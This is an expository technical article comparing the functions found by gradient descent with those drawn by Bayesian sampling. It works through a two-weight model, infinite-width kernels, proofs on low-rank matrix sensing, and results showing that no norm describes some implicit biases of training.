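# Where gradient descent and Bayesian sampling find different neural network functions

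## Two ways to choose among functions that fit the data

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Nearly everyone does this with some form of gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly moves each one a little in the direction that lowers the error on the examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the common variant that estimates the direction from a few examples at a time.

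Modern networks tend to have far more weights than training examples, so a huge number of weight settings fit the examples perfectly but give different outputs on other inputs. Some of these settings generalize, which means that they also give correct outputs on new inputs, and some are no better than guessing. Ordinary training routinely finds settings that generalize, and there are two broad explanations. One is that gradient descent has an implicit bias, which means that it tends to find certain solutions over others that fit equally well. The other is that, because of the architecture, most of the weight settings that fit the data generalize, so almost any search will find a good one. Training would then behave roughly like Bayesian sampling, in which one draws weights at random and keeps only the draws that fit the data. People who hold these two views can agree about how often a network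 will be right on familiar inputs and still disagree about which function it computes, and therefore about what it will do on unfamiliar inputs.

### From weights to functions

Many weight settings compute the same function. (Exchange two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, and the output does not change.) Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, gave the name parameter-function map to the rule M that takes a weight setting θ to the function the network then computes. Any probability distribution p(θ) over weights becomes, through this map, a distribution over functions. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, write the probability of a function f, its prior mass, as

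P(f) = ∫ 1[M(θ) = f] p(θ) dθ

where the bracket equals 1 if the weights θ compute f and 0 if they do not. In words, P(f) is the probability that a network with random weights already computes f before any training.

These probabilities are very unequal. Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one yes-or-no output. Seven such inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. They drew up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. The r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(89r), and the common functions were simple, meaning that their output tables compress well. If the same curve holds down to the rarest function, P(f) spans 39 orders of magnitude. The measured probabilities already differ greatly, but the full range is an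 extrapolation, since ten billion draws cannot reveal a frequency much below 10⁻¹⁰.

Now bring in a training set S. Bayesian inference with noiseless data deletes every function that gets an example wrong and rescales the rest. The result is the posterior:

P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits every example in S, and 0 otherwise

Here P(S) is the total prior mass of all the functions that fit the data. It is constant for a given training set, so the ratio of posterior masses between two functions that fit equals the ratio of their prior masses.

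A Bayesian sampler can return a function with a tiny prior mass if the other functions that fit the data have tiny prior masses too. This matters most for random labels, because any function that fits the shuffled labels of a training set is complicated and has a tiny prior mass. If only two functions fit, with prior masses of 10⁻³⁰ and 10⁻³³, the sampler returns the more probable one 99.9% of the time. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017) shows that even a plain logistic regression can memorize random labels. The model had 784 weights and one bias, and with weak regularization it perfectly fit random labels on 800 images of handwritten zeros and ones. At every strength of regularization they tried, its Bayesian evidence, the counterpart of P(S) in their model, was worse than that of a model that assigns equal odds to both labels.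 Low evidence is a good reason not to expect generalization, but it doesn't indicate which of the fitting functions a sampler would return. The fact that gradient descent can memorize noise is therefore not enough to show a departure from Bayesian sampling, which requires a comparison among functions that fit the data.

The training side needs a distribution too. Mingard and colleagues define the optimizer distribution as

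P_OPT(f|S) = ∫∫ 1[M(θ_end) = f] p_OPT(θ_end | θ_start, S) p_init(θ_start) dθ_start dθ_end

which looks worse than it is. Initialize a network at random, train it until it gets every example in S right, record which function it computes, and do this many times over. P_OPT(f|S) is the fraction of runs that end at f. (Mingard and colleagues used between ten thousand and a million trained networks for each estimate.) The two distributions measure different regions of weight space. The posterior depends on how much of the space computes f, while the optimizer distribution depends on how much of it leads to f when training starts there. Nothing guarantees that those volumes match. Valle Pérez and colleagues adopted it as an informal assumption that SGD "samples the zero-error region close to uniformly", and two years later Mingard and colleagues measured both distributions and reported broad agreement.

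Any such measurement requires a definition of when two networks compute the same function. Two networks with real-valued outputs practically never agree to the last decimal place, so if exact agreement were required, every run would produce a different function. Mingard and colleagues used two-class problems and treated two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels on a chosen test set. With 100 test images, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible functions. A larger test set distinguishes more functions and lowers the probability of each. The choice of test inputs also matters, because two networks can give the same labels on images like the training images but different labels on less familiar ones.

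### Guess and check

Bayesian sampling can be done by guess and check, which draws random weights repeatedly and stops at the first set that fits the training data. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, note that one run is equivalent to a single draw from the posterior. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, used guess and check to separate the effects of the architecture and the optimizer on generalization. The average test error of the networks it finds estimates the expected test error of a random network, given that the network has zero training error. If changing the width or depth affects this average and the SGD average in the same way, the architecture is responsible. If it affects them differently, the optimizer has added its own bias.

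The procedure is slow because it takes 1/P(S) draws on average. If all labellings were equally likely, 32 examples from two classes would need 2³² draws, a little over four billion. Structured labels need fewer because the prior favours simple functions, but the number still grows quickly with more examples and more classes. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that Peleg and Hein's experiments used at most 32 training samples. For larger training sets, researchers have to estimate the posterior indirectly.

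The volume hypothesis is easiest to state in terms of guess and check. Alexander and colleagues define the volume of a set of weight settings as its posterior probability, and the hypothesis is that settings that generalize well have much more volume than settings that do not. If so, guess and check generalizes well. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, use the same name for the claim that relative volume is, apart from the loss, the main determinant of which networks gradient descent produces. Their claim is close to saying that P_OPT(f|S) tracks P_B(f|S), and it neither implies the claim about generalization nor follows from it. A posterior could have 95% of its mass on functions that generalize while gradient descent finds functions in the other 5%, or only an unusual few within the 95%. The two distributions could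 also coincide on a task where both generalize badly. The name "volume hypothesis" is best kept for the claim about generalization, which is how Pakman and colleagues use it.

Pakman and colleagues also caution that whether a region of weight space "generalizes" depends on the true function behind the data, which the training set alone does not determine. This seems right. They would rather attribute large volumes of well-generalizing weights to simplicity bias, the concentration of prior mass on simple functions, which helps when the true function is simple.

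Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a version of this for ReLU networks, whose neurons output zero for any negative input. Suppose that a small network of width w and depth d explains the data, and draw a much larger network, of width W and depth D, uniformly from the bounded weight settings that fit n examples. With high probability, its error is at most of order wdWD/n, up to logarithmic factors. This bound grows only linearly with W, while the number of weights in the large network grows with the square of W. The proof embeds the small network in the large one in many slightly different ways. Together, these copies occupy so much volume that the badly generalizing fits, which must match every example by luck, are a small minority. The theorem supports the volume hypothesis when a small network explains the data, but the proof doesn't involve gradient descent, so it leaves open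 whether training and sampling choose the same functions.

### A model with two weights

A simple case is a linear model that outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ on an input (x₁, x₂) and has one training example, the input (2, 1) with target 2. The model fits this example perfectly when 2w₁ + w₂ = 2, which describes a line in the plane of weights. Each point on the line gives a different function, so the parameter-function map has no redundancy here.

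When gradient descent on the squared error starts from (0, 0), the weights can move only along the direction of the input (2, 1), because the gradient is always a multiple of it. They stop at the multiple c(2, 1) that satisfies the equation, which requires 5c = 2. The result is (0.8, 0.4), the point on the line of solutions nearest the origin. Every run ends there, so P_OPT puts all its probability on one function.

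For the sampler, let the prior on each weight be an independent standard normal distribution. If guess and check accepts any draw whose output on the training input is within 0.01 of the target, about one draw in 420 succeeds. In the limit of an exact fit, the posterior consists of the points

(w₁, w₂) = (0.8, 0.4) + t(1, −2)/√5, with t standard normal

so it spreads out along the line, centred on the trained solution. A posterior sample lands within 0.01 of that solution when t is between −0.01 and 0.01, which happens about 0.8% of the time. More free directions make this much worse. With ten of them, the chance of landing within 0.01 of the trained solution along every one is 0.008 to the tenth power, or about 10⁻²¹. And yet the trained solution is the single most probable point of the posterior! In many dimensions, almost none of the mass of a Gaussian lies close to its peak.

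Gradient descent and Bayesian sampling agree more often if two functions count as the same whenever their outputs on the new input (0, 1) have the same sign. That output is w₂. Gradient descent from zero always gives w₂ = 0.4, which is positive. Under the posterior, w₂ has mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.89, so the two procedures agree in about 67% of draws, compared with 0.8% under the stricter standard.

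Now change only the starting point, and begin each run from a draw of the prior instead of from zero. Say the draw is (1, −1). Its output on the training input is 1, which falls short of the target by 1, and gradient descent corrects the shortfall by adding (0.4, 0.2), ending at (1.4, −0.8). In general,

w_end = w_start + (2, 1) × (2 − output at w_start) / 5

The correction moves the weights straight towards the line without changing their position along it. That position starts with a standard normal distribution, which is also its distribution under the posterior, so each run returns an exact posterior sample. In *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning*, Antorán (2024) writes posterior samples for Bayesian linear models in the same form, as a prior draw plus a correction towards the data, and credits the "sample-then-optimise" strategy to Matthews and colleagues (2017).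 Whether training agrees with sampling can therefore depend on the initialization, as it does here, even when the model, dataset and loss function are fixed.

### Networks of infinite width

Real networks are nonlinear in their weights, and nobody can write down their posterior or optimizer distribution exactly. At infinite width, both become tractable using two objects that are easy to confuse because their names and formulas are similar.

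The neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) describes random networks. Each neuron adds up contributions from all the neurons in the layer before it. When the weights are independent and random and the layer is very wide, the central limit theorem makes the sum Gaussian. Radford Neal showed this for one hidden layer in 1994, and Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended it to deep networks. The outputs on any finite set of inputs then have a joint Gaussian distribution, which is what it means for the random function to be a Gaussian process. Its kernel K(x, x′), the covariance between the outputs at two inputs, can be worked out layer by layer. Given training inputs X with targets Y, the posterior for the output at a new input x is Gaussian with

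mean K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ Y and variance K(x, x) − K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ K(X, x)

The NNGP is the infinite-width form of the Bayesian prior, and conditioning it on data gives the infinite-width form of the posterior without any training. Mingard and colleagues used the NNGP to approximate P_B(f|S) for finite networks with fairly wide layers.

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, looked at how a small gradient step on one input changes the output at another. The answer is the inner product of two gradients with respect to the weights, Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′). Under squared error the output at x then changes at the rate

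−Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

In an ordinary network Θ is itself a moving target, because the gradients change with the weights. Jacot and colleagues proved that, under a particular scaling of the weights, Θ at infinite width does not depend on the random draw and stays constant throughout training. One can then solve for the end point:

f_end(x) = f_start(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (Y − f_start(X))

Like the two-weight formula, this is a random start plus a correction. A constant kernel also rules out feature learning, which is a change in the network's internal representation that alters which inputs it treats as similar.

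Training an infinitely wide network from a random start does not generally give a posterior sample, although it did for the two weights. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) showed in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that the trained functions follow a Gaussian process, but one that is not the posterior of any probabilistic model. They allow a possible exception when K and Θ are multiples of each other. The two-weight model meets that condition, since both of its kernels equal x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′. It no longer does if the prior variance of w₁ is raised from 1 to 4, because K becomes 4x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′ while Θ is unchanged. The posterior's centre then moves to about (0.94, 0.12), because the prior lets w₁ vary more. Gradient descent from draws of this prior still averages (0.8, 0.4), and its end points have a standard deviation along the line of 1.26, compared with 1.08 for the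 posterior.

He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, explain that the mismatch arises in deep networks because K is only the last layer's share of Θ. Training changes the earlier layers too, and the random starting function lacks the variance to match. Freezing the earlier layers and training only the last one restores exact posterior sampling. Their own remedy adds a random, untrainable function to each network to supply the missing variance. This also gives exact posterior samples, but under a prior with kernel Θ instead of K. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, restate that ordinary ensembles do not sample the posterior exactly, and recover posterior samples by training networks against a specially built random target. Even in the best-understood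 limit, then, exact agreement requires some modification of ordinary training. This does not establish how large the gap is in any given case, and small gaps in a kernel may change few labels.

### Three kinds of divergence

Sampling can miss a function that training finds, in which case P_OPT(f|S) is substantial but the function's posterior mass is negligible. This happens in the linear model with ten free directions when training starts from zero and a function has to match to within 0.01. Showing that it happens requires an estimate or a bound for the posterior mass. A small prior mass is not enough, because the other functions that fit the data may be just as improbable under the prior.

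Sampling can also favour a function, or a recognizable family of functions, that gradient descent seldom or never reaches. In the two-weight model, a third of the posterior mass is on functions that give a negative output on the input (0, 1), but training from zero never produces one. Both distributions sum to one, so if training over-produces some functions, it must under-produce others. But the shortfall may be spread over so many functions that sampling hardly favours any of them. The cases worth separate study are those where the shortfall falls on an identifiable function or family.

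Finally, comparisons of training with "Bayesian sampling" often use the NNGP, because guess and check takes too much computation for networks of useful size. The NNGP need not equal the posterior of a finite network. A finite Bayesian network can have internal features that depend on the data, while the NNGP under standard scaling cannot. A trained network might therefore match either the NNGP or its own posterior without matching the other. When a trained network outperforms an infinite-width kernel, the reason may be gradient descent or the network's finite width, which a Bayesian sampler of the same network would share.

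## Proofs that gradient descent finds low-rank matrices that sampling misses

Proofs about gradient descent and sampling mostly concern models much simpler than the networks people use. Alexander and colleagues give what is, to their knowledge, the first proof that sampling by guess and check can generalize worse than gradient descent. In their task, filling in a matrix from partial information, gradient descent recovers the true matrix, while guess and check has a negligible probability of returning a matrix close to it.

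### Matrix sensing and matrix factorization

The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rows needed to build all the others by scaling and adding. In a rank-one matrix, every row is a multiple of a single row. Suppose a 2 by 2 matrix has 1 and 2 in its first row and 3 at the start of its second. Any number could fill the last place, but only 6 gives the matrix rank one.

Low-rank matrix sensing is the general version of this puzzle. The learner wants to find an unknown matrix W* of low rank r, and has n measurements of it:

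yᵢ = ⟨Aᵢ, W*⟩

Each Aᵢ is a known matrix, and the bracket means multiplying two matrices entry by entry and summing the results. In machine learning terms, the Aᵢ are the training inputs, the yᵢ are their labels, and each candidate matrix W is a function that takes A to ⟨A, W⟩. There are fewer measurements than entries, so infinitely many matrices fit. Any matrix that fits gives the correct output on every linear combination of the Aᵢ, so it can only be wrong in the directions orthogonal to all of them (the free directions). The generalization loss is the average squared error over these directions.

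Low rank can make up for the missing measurements if the measurements detect every low-rank matrix. The usual condition is the restricted isometry property (RIP). The measurements have this property of order ρ, with a constant δ between 0 and 1, if every matrix W of rank at most ρ satisfies

(1 − δ)‖W‖² ≤ Σᵢ ⟨Aᵢ, W⟩² ≤ (1 + δ)‖W‖²

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Now take two matrices of rank r that agree on every measurement. Their difference has rank at most 2r and all its measurements are zero, so the RIP of order 2r forces the difference itself to be zero. Only one matrix of rank r fits the data, although infinitely many matrices of higher rank fit too.

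Writing the learned matrix as a product of weight matrices, W = W_d ⋯ W₂W₁, turns this into a small neural network. The number of factors d is the depth, and the inner dimension k of the product is the width. This matrix factorization is equivalent to a network without nonlinearities. A more general form applies an activation function to each entry between the factors. The width is at least the smaller dimension of W, so the architecture does not force W to have low rank.

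### Why a good fit stops helping as width grows

In this setting, guess and check scales its random weights so that the entries of the product keep a steady size as the width grows, and it accepts a draw when the mean squared training error L_train is below a threshold ε_train. Theorem 1 of Alexander and colleagues is about the generalization loss L_gen of the accepted draws. For a fixed depth and fixed thresholds,

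P(L_gen < ε_gen | L_train < ε_train) − P(L_gen < ε_gen) → 0 as k → ∞

The first term is the chance that an accepted draw generalizes, and the second is the chance that a completely random draw does. At large width the two are the same, so keeping only the draws that fit the data does not make them more likely to generalize. For Gaussian weights, the gap is at most of order 1/√k.

The proof treats each column of W as the output of an ordinary fully connected network, with the same weights for every column, on an input that has a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere. By the NNGP limit, the entries of W therefore become jointly Gaussian as the width grows. They also become independent if the activation is anti-symmetric (σ(−x) = −σ(x)), as linear and tanh activations are. Two different columns use different first-layer weights, and an anti-symmetric activation averages to zero on each, so the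 covariance between the columns is zero. The same argument applies to every later layer. In the limit, the entries of W are therefore independent Gaussians with equal variance, which makes the components of W along orthogonal directions independent. The free directions are by definition orthogonal to the measured ones, so the learner's measurements carry no information about the components along the free directions.

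In a rank-one matrix, W₁₁W₂₂ always equals W₁₂W₂₁, so three entries determine the fourth. In a two-layer linear factorization with random weights, this relationship disappears as the width k grows. If each entry of W has variance one, the average of the product W₁₁W₂₂W₁₂W₂₁ is exactly 1/k. It is 1 at width one, where every draw has rank one, and falls towards 0, the value for independent entries, at large widths. Sampling a wide factorization that matches the 1, 2 and 3 in the puzzle therefore fills the last place with a random number centred on zero.

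The finite-width version is weaker than it looks. If p is the probability that the limiting Gaussian matrix fits the training data, the proof bounds the advantage of accepted draws by

(2c/√k) / (p − c/√k)

for some unspecified constant c. The bound means nothing until the width exceeds (c/p)². If c were 1 and one draw in a million fitted the data, that would be a width of 10¹²! So the theorem establishes where guess and check ends up, and only experiments can indicate how soon it gets there.

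The theorem also fixes the training threshold before the width grows, so a stricter threshold at each width might still make guess and check succeed. An appendix rules this out, but only for square matrices, linear activation, depth two, Gaussian weights and the special case of a true matrix of zeros. The theorem doesn't conflict with Madhow and Wang's guarantee for random ReLU networks that fit the data, because their error bound becomes uninformative when the width grows and the number of examples stays fixed.

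### The size of the gap for a 5 by 5 matrix

A 5 by 5 matrix has 25 entries, so 15 independent measurements leave ten free directions. A rank-one matrix of this size has only nine adjustable numbers (five for the column and five for the row, minus one because doubling the column and halving the row gives the same matrix), so 15 measurements are in principle enough to determine it.

In the wide limit, a sampled matrix has an independent Gaussian component along each free direction. If the entries have variance one, the chance that one component is within 0.1 of the true value is at most 0.08, and it is lower if the true value is not zero. The chance that all ten are that close is at most 0.08¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹¹. With standard Gaussian weights and the scaling that Alexander and colleagues use, the entries have variance 1/5, which raises the bound to about 3 × 10⁻⁸. These bounds hold for both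 the prior and the posterior, because fitting the data doesn't change the distribution of the free components.

Doing "no better than chance" can be worse than answering zero in every free direction. With variance 1/5 and a randomly oriented true matrix of norm one, a wide sampled matrix has an average generalization loss of about 0.24, compared with 0.04 for answering zero.

### What gradient descent does instead

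*Implicit Balancing and Regularization* (Soltanolkotabi, Stöger and Xie, 2023) proves the matching guarantee for training. It covers a linear factorization of depth two whose weights start as Gaussian numbers multiplied by a small factor α. If the measurements satisfy the RIP of order 2r + 1 with a small enough constant, and the step size and α are small enough, gradient descent gets within an error of order α^(3/5) of the true matrix with high probability. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. The number of Gaussian measurements that suffices depends on the true matrix's dimensions, its rank, and the ratio of its largest to its smallest nonzero singular value (the singular values are the strengths of its rank-one components), but not on the width of the factorization.

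Together, the two theorems imply that in some cases, training a linear factorization of depth two ends near W* while the posterior gives the neighbourhood of W* almost no mass. But the comparison changes the scale of the weights as well as the search method. The recovery theorem needs the starting weights to shrink as the width k grows, while the prior for guess and check keeps its scale. In Alexander and colleagues' restatement, the variance of the starting weights, before the usual scaling with width, has to fall as fast as k^(−13.5), so doubling the width cuts it by a factor of more than ten thousand.

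This matters because gradient descent from a draw of that prior would do no better than sampling in the infinite-width limit. In that limit, the NNGP kernel and the NTK of a two-layer linear factorization are both multiples of the identity, so entries start out independent and each responds only to its own gradient. Training from the prior therefore returns an exact posterior sample, as in the two-weight model, and the free directions would keep their random starting values. Stöger and Soltanolkotabi (2021) similarly note in *Small random initialization is akin to spectral learning* that theory based on the NTK needs a larger initialization and does not recover the matrix.

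Gradient descent needs a factorization of W as well as a small start to reach the low-rank answer. When it runs directly on the entries of W, starting from zero, it never leaves the span of the Aᵢ, so it would put 0 in the last place of the 2 by 2 puzzle. When it runs on a factorization, it ends close to 6 if it starts small enough.

### How rank grows one component at a time

The mechanism is easiest to see in the symmetric case, W = UUᵀ, which Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, work through in continuous time. While U is tiny, the model's output is close to zero and the gradient of the loss with respect to W hardly changes. Call its negative Q. The weights then follow

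dU/dt = QU

and the part of U along each eigenvector of Q grows like e^(μt), where μ is the corresponding eigenvalue. Growth is proportional to current size, so a component with a larger eigenvalue pulls away exponentially from the rest. Power iteration, the standard method for finding the leading eigenvector of a matrix, works in the same way. The matrix Q is a crude estimate of the truth built from the measurements, and the RIP ensures that its leading eigenvectors point roughly the right way. Stöger and Soltanolkotabi show that the first steps of gradient descent closely follow power iteration. After that the weights move away from a saddle point, where the gradient vanishes without the loss being at a minimum, and then converge quickly on the true matrix.

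Li and colleagues also solve the special case where the learner observes the whole matrix. If every component starts at size α, a component whose true size is μ has at time t the size

σ(t) = αμ / (α + (μ − α)e^(−2μt))

A component of true size μ that starts at size α stays near zero until about time log(1/α)/(2μ) and then rises sharply to μ. If α is one millionth, a component of true size 1 rises around t = 7 and one of true size 0.5 around t = 14. At t = 10 they have reached 0.998 and 0.02, so the learned matrix is almost exactly rank one. With α = 0.01 the stages overlap, and the second component is already at 0.18 when the first reaches 0.88. *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (2025) quantifies this separation for a fully observed matrix, including how small α must be for training to pass close to the best approximation of each rank in turn.

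With incomplete measurements there is no such formula. Li and colleagues argue that training from a vanishingly small initialization is equivalent to a procedure called greedy low-rank learning. The procedure first uses gradient descent to fit the best rank-one matrix it can reach. If the loss is still above its minimum, it adds a tiny new component in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, trains again at rank two, and so on. Once a low-rank matrix fits every measurement, the gradient is zero and the remaining components stop growing while they are still tiny, so the free directions of W end up with structure instead of noise.

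The equivalence for depth two rests on some technical assumptions, and for deeper factorizations the proof covers only the early part of training. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2019) had already described incremental growth in deep matrix sensing, and *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) conjectures that deep linear networks follow the same greedy path, first fitting a network of width one, then of width two. Greedy search does not guarantee the lowest possible rank in every problem. It also differs from keeping the matrix small, since in some matrix completion problems (where the measurements are single entries) training lowers the rank while every norm grows.

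### Experiments with width

Alexander and colleagues tested their first theorem on 5 by 5 matrices of rank one and norm one, with 15 measurements and factorizations of depth two. They ran eight trials with different random seeds for each width. In each trial, they made a hundred million draws for guess and check and averaged the generalization loss over the draws that passed the threshold. As the width grew, this loss rose to the level of a single random draw that ignores the data. Gradient descent started from weights scaled down a thousandfold and generalized well at every width. The pattern was the same for linear, tanh and Leaky ReLU activations, although gradient descent did somewhat worse with Leaky ReLU, which the theorem does not cover because it is not anti-symmetric. The pattern also held for rank-two matrices with 22 measurements, for uniformly distributed weights and for matrix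 completion.

Guess and check accepted any matrix with a training loss below 0.02, which is a loose threshold because a matrix of zeros has an average loss of 0.04 in this set-up. A stricter threshold might well have helped guess and check at small widths, though presumably not at very large ones. Fifteen measurements are also too few for the recovery theorem to apply, because for any 15 measurements, some nonzero matrix of rank at most two gives zero on all of them, which violates the RIP. Gradient descent found the right matrix anyway, so it didn't need the theorem's conditions to hold here.

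Peleg and Hein's experiments on image data likewise found that extra width helped gradient descent but not guess and check. Pakman and colleagues found that the advantage of gradient learning in networks with binary weights generally shrinks as the training set grows.

### Depth helps guess and check

By contrast, Theorem 2 of Alexander and colleagues shows that guess and check almost always succeeds when the factorization is deep enough. The theorem assumes that the true matrix has rank one and norm one, the activation is linear, the measurements satisfy the RIP of order two, and the prior draws Gaussian weight matrices and rescales them so that their product also has norm one. Under these assumptions, an accepted draw has a generalization loss below a constant times ε_train with probability 1 − O(1/d), where d is the depth.

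This happens because a product of many random matrices is nearly rank one. Each factor stretches some directions more than others, and these differences compound, so the ratio between the largest and second-largest singular values grows exponentially with depth. The difference between a sampled matrix and the true one is then nearly rank two, so by the RIP a small error on the measurements implies a small error on the whole matrix. The failure rate of order 1/d accounts for cases where the first and last factors nearly cancel the dominant direction. The proof must also show that accepted draws do not become vanishingly rare. This holds because all orientations are equally likely under the prior and a fixed number of small balls covers all the rank-one matrices of norm one.

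The experiments used width five, depths from two to ten, a billion draws per trial and a stricter threshold of 0.0035. Guess and check improved with depth and approached the performance of gradient descent. Beyond depth ten, gradient descent took too long because its gradients become very small.

The two theorems are compatible because one fixes the depth and lets the width grow, while the other fixes the width and lets the depth grow. For linear Gaussian factorizations of an m by m′ matrix, the distance between the product and a matrix of independent entries is at most of order (d − 1)√(mm′/k), so a deeper factorization may need far more width before its entries are nearly independent. The theorems also use different priors. The prior in Theorem 2 gives every draw the same norm as the true matrix and, at large depth, also favours the true rank, so the sampler starts with a lot of information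 about the true matrix. Guess and check still improved with depth in experiments without this rescaling, and in others where the true matrix had rank two, but neither case has a proof. Practical networks are both wide and deep, and they have nonlinearities that these theorems exclude, so the theorems do not show which effect would be stronger in practice.

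## Proofs that no norm describes some biases of training

Gradient descent from a small start tends to find low-rank matrices, and researchers first tried to explain this with a norm. A norm measures the size of a vector or matrix. It doubles when every entry doubles, and the norm of a sum is never larger than the sum of the norms. Norms already described the result of training in some linear models. In linear regression, gradient descent from zero ends at the fitting weights with the smallest ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares), as in the two-weight model. For linear classifiers with the logistic loss and separable classes, the weights converge in direction to those with the largest margin, and finding these is also a minimum-norm problem. Other optimizers maximize other margins. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*,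 describe a widespread hope that neural networks would follow the same pattern with a different norm.

A norm would also suit the Bayesian picture. A Gaussian prior has a density proportional to exp(−‖θ‖²/2σ²), so the most probable weights that fit the data exactly are the ones with the smallest norm. More generally, suppose that training always minimized some function R(θ) among the weights that fit. A prior proportional to exp(−R(θ)) would then have a posterior that peaks at the trained solution, and one could predict the result of training without following its path. (A peak may hold almost none of the mass, but dividing R by a small constant would concentrate the posterior there.)

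Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that gradient descent on a two-layer matrix factorization, with small steps and a start near zero, finds the fitting matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. With a Gaussian prior on the two factors, the posterior peaks at the same matrix, because the smallest possible value of (‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²)/2 for a given product W₂W₁ is the product's nuclear norm. In 2019, Arora and colleagues conjectured that no norm could describe gradient descent's bias, whatever the depth of the factorization.

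### A missing entry that grows without limit

Razin and Cohen settled the matter with a 2 by 2 matrix. The learner is given a 1 in the top right, a 1 in the bottom left and a 0 in the bottom right, and has to fill in the top left entry, w. The determinant is w × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1 for every w, so no completion that matches the three given entries has rank one. But the singular values have product 1 and difference |w|, so the matrix gets closer to rank one as |w| grows. Both singular values are 1 at w = 0, and they are about 10.1 and 0.1 at w = 10.

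A small norm therefore conflicts with low rank. The nuclear norm is √(w² + 4), which is smallest at w = 0, and for any other norm the minimizing values of w lie in some bounded interval. Effective rank, a continuous version of rank computed from the entropy of the singular values, has its maximum of 2 at w = 0, falls to about 1.06 at w = 10, and approaches 1 as |w| goes to infinity.

Razin and Cohen prove that training can drive every norm of the matrix to infinity while its distance from the nearest rank-one matrix shrinks to zero. They study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on a factorization of depth two or more. Each singular value of the product matrix changes at a rate proportional to its own size, or to a higher power of it in deeper factorizations, so it can't reach zero in finite time and the determinant can't change sign. If the determinant starts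 out positive, the product of the diagonal entries always exceeds the product of the other two. As the loss goes to zero, the product of those other two entries approaches 1 and the bottom right entry approaches 0, so |w| must go to infinity to keep the determinant positive. If each observed entry is within 0.01 of its target, |w| is above 98.

The proof requires the determinant to start positive, which has probability one half for the usual random starts because flipping the sign of a row flips the sign of the determinant. It also requires the loss to go to zero, which Razin and Cohen prove only for depth two with a start at a multiple of the identity matrix. In their experiments at other depths and with random starts, ordinary gradient descent with small steps also drove the loss down and the missing entry up. Finally, the layers must start balanced, which for two layers means W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ.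 Small random starts are nearly balanced because the mismatch shrinks with the weights. A wide factorization with weights of ordinary size is far from balanced, so the proof does not conflict with the infinite-width limit, where training leaves the missing entry at its random starting value.

The wide-limit theorem of Alexander and colleagues implies that, in a wide random factorization with entries of variance one, w remains an independent standard normal variable after the sampler has matched the other three entries. The chance that |w| exceeds 10 is therefore about 1.5 × 10⁻²³. Under gradient flow with a positive starting determinant, |w| passes 10 by the time the loss falls to 0.0035. The contrast is weaker in narrow factorizations. At width two, the density of w falls off only exponentially, so large values are much less rare.

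The argument also works when the unobserved entry w stays finite. If the observed 0 is changed to 0.01, the completion with the smallest nuclear norm has w = 0.01, while the rank-one completion has w = 100. If the determinant starts positive and the loss goes to zero, w must end at 100 or more. Razin and Cohen say that their result does not formally refute the nuclear norm conjecture, because their example may not satisfy its technical conditions. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, credit the formal refutation to Li and colleagues, whose greedy low-rank learning can end at a matrix other than the one with the smallest nuclear norm.

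### One ReLU neuron is enough

Razin and Cohen's example rules out norms as descriptions of the bias, but not other functions. Effective rank, for instance, describes the bias well. Vardi and Shamir prove that no function of the weights alone describes the bias of gradient flow when it trains a single ReLU neuron, max(0, w · x), from zero on the squared error.

The example has three training inputs, (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ), with targets 16, 18 and 0. Every weight vector (5, −1, s) with s ≤ 0 fits all three, and the shortest has s = 0. Training ends at s = 0 when γ = 0, but near −0.04 when γ = 1, near −0.11 when γ = 2 and near −0.21 when γ = 5. This happens because the second weight rises before it falls to −1. While this weight is positive, the neuron responds to the third input, whose target is 0, so the gradient pushes the third weight down. Once the response reaches zero, the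 gradient from that input vanishes and the third weight stops changing.

Suppose that training always minimizes some R(w) among the weights that fit. All the end points above fit all the datasets, so R must be equal at all of them. Rotating and rescaling the data gives more sets of points where R must be equal, and Vardi and Shamir show that R must therefore be constant everywhere except possibly at zero. For the same reason, if a prior with a positive density had a posterior that peaked at the trained neuron for every dataset, its density would have to be constant everywhere except possibly at zero. No such prior exists, because a constant density over all of space isn't a probability distribution.

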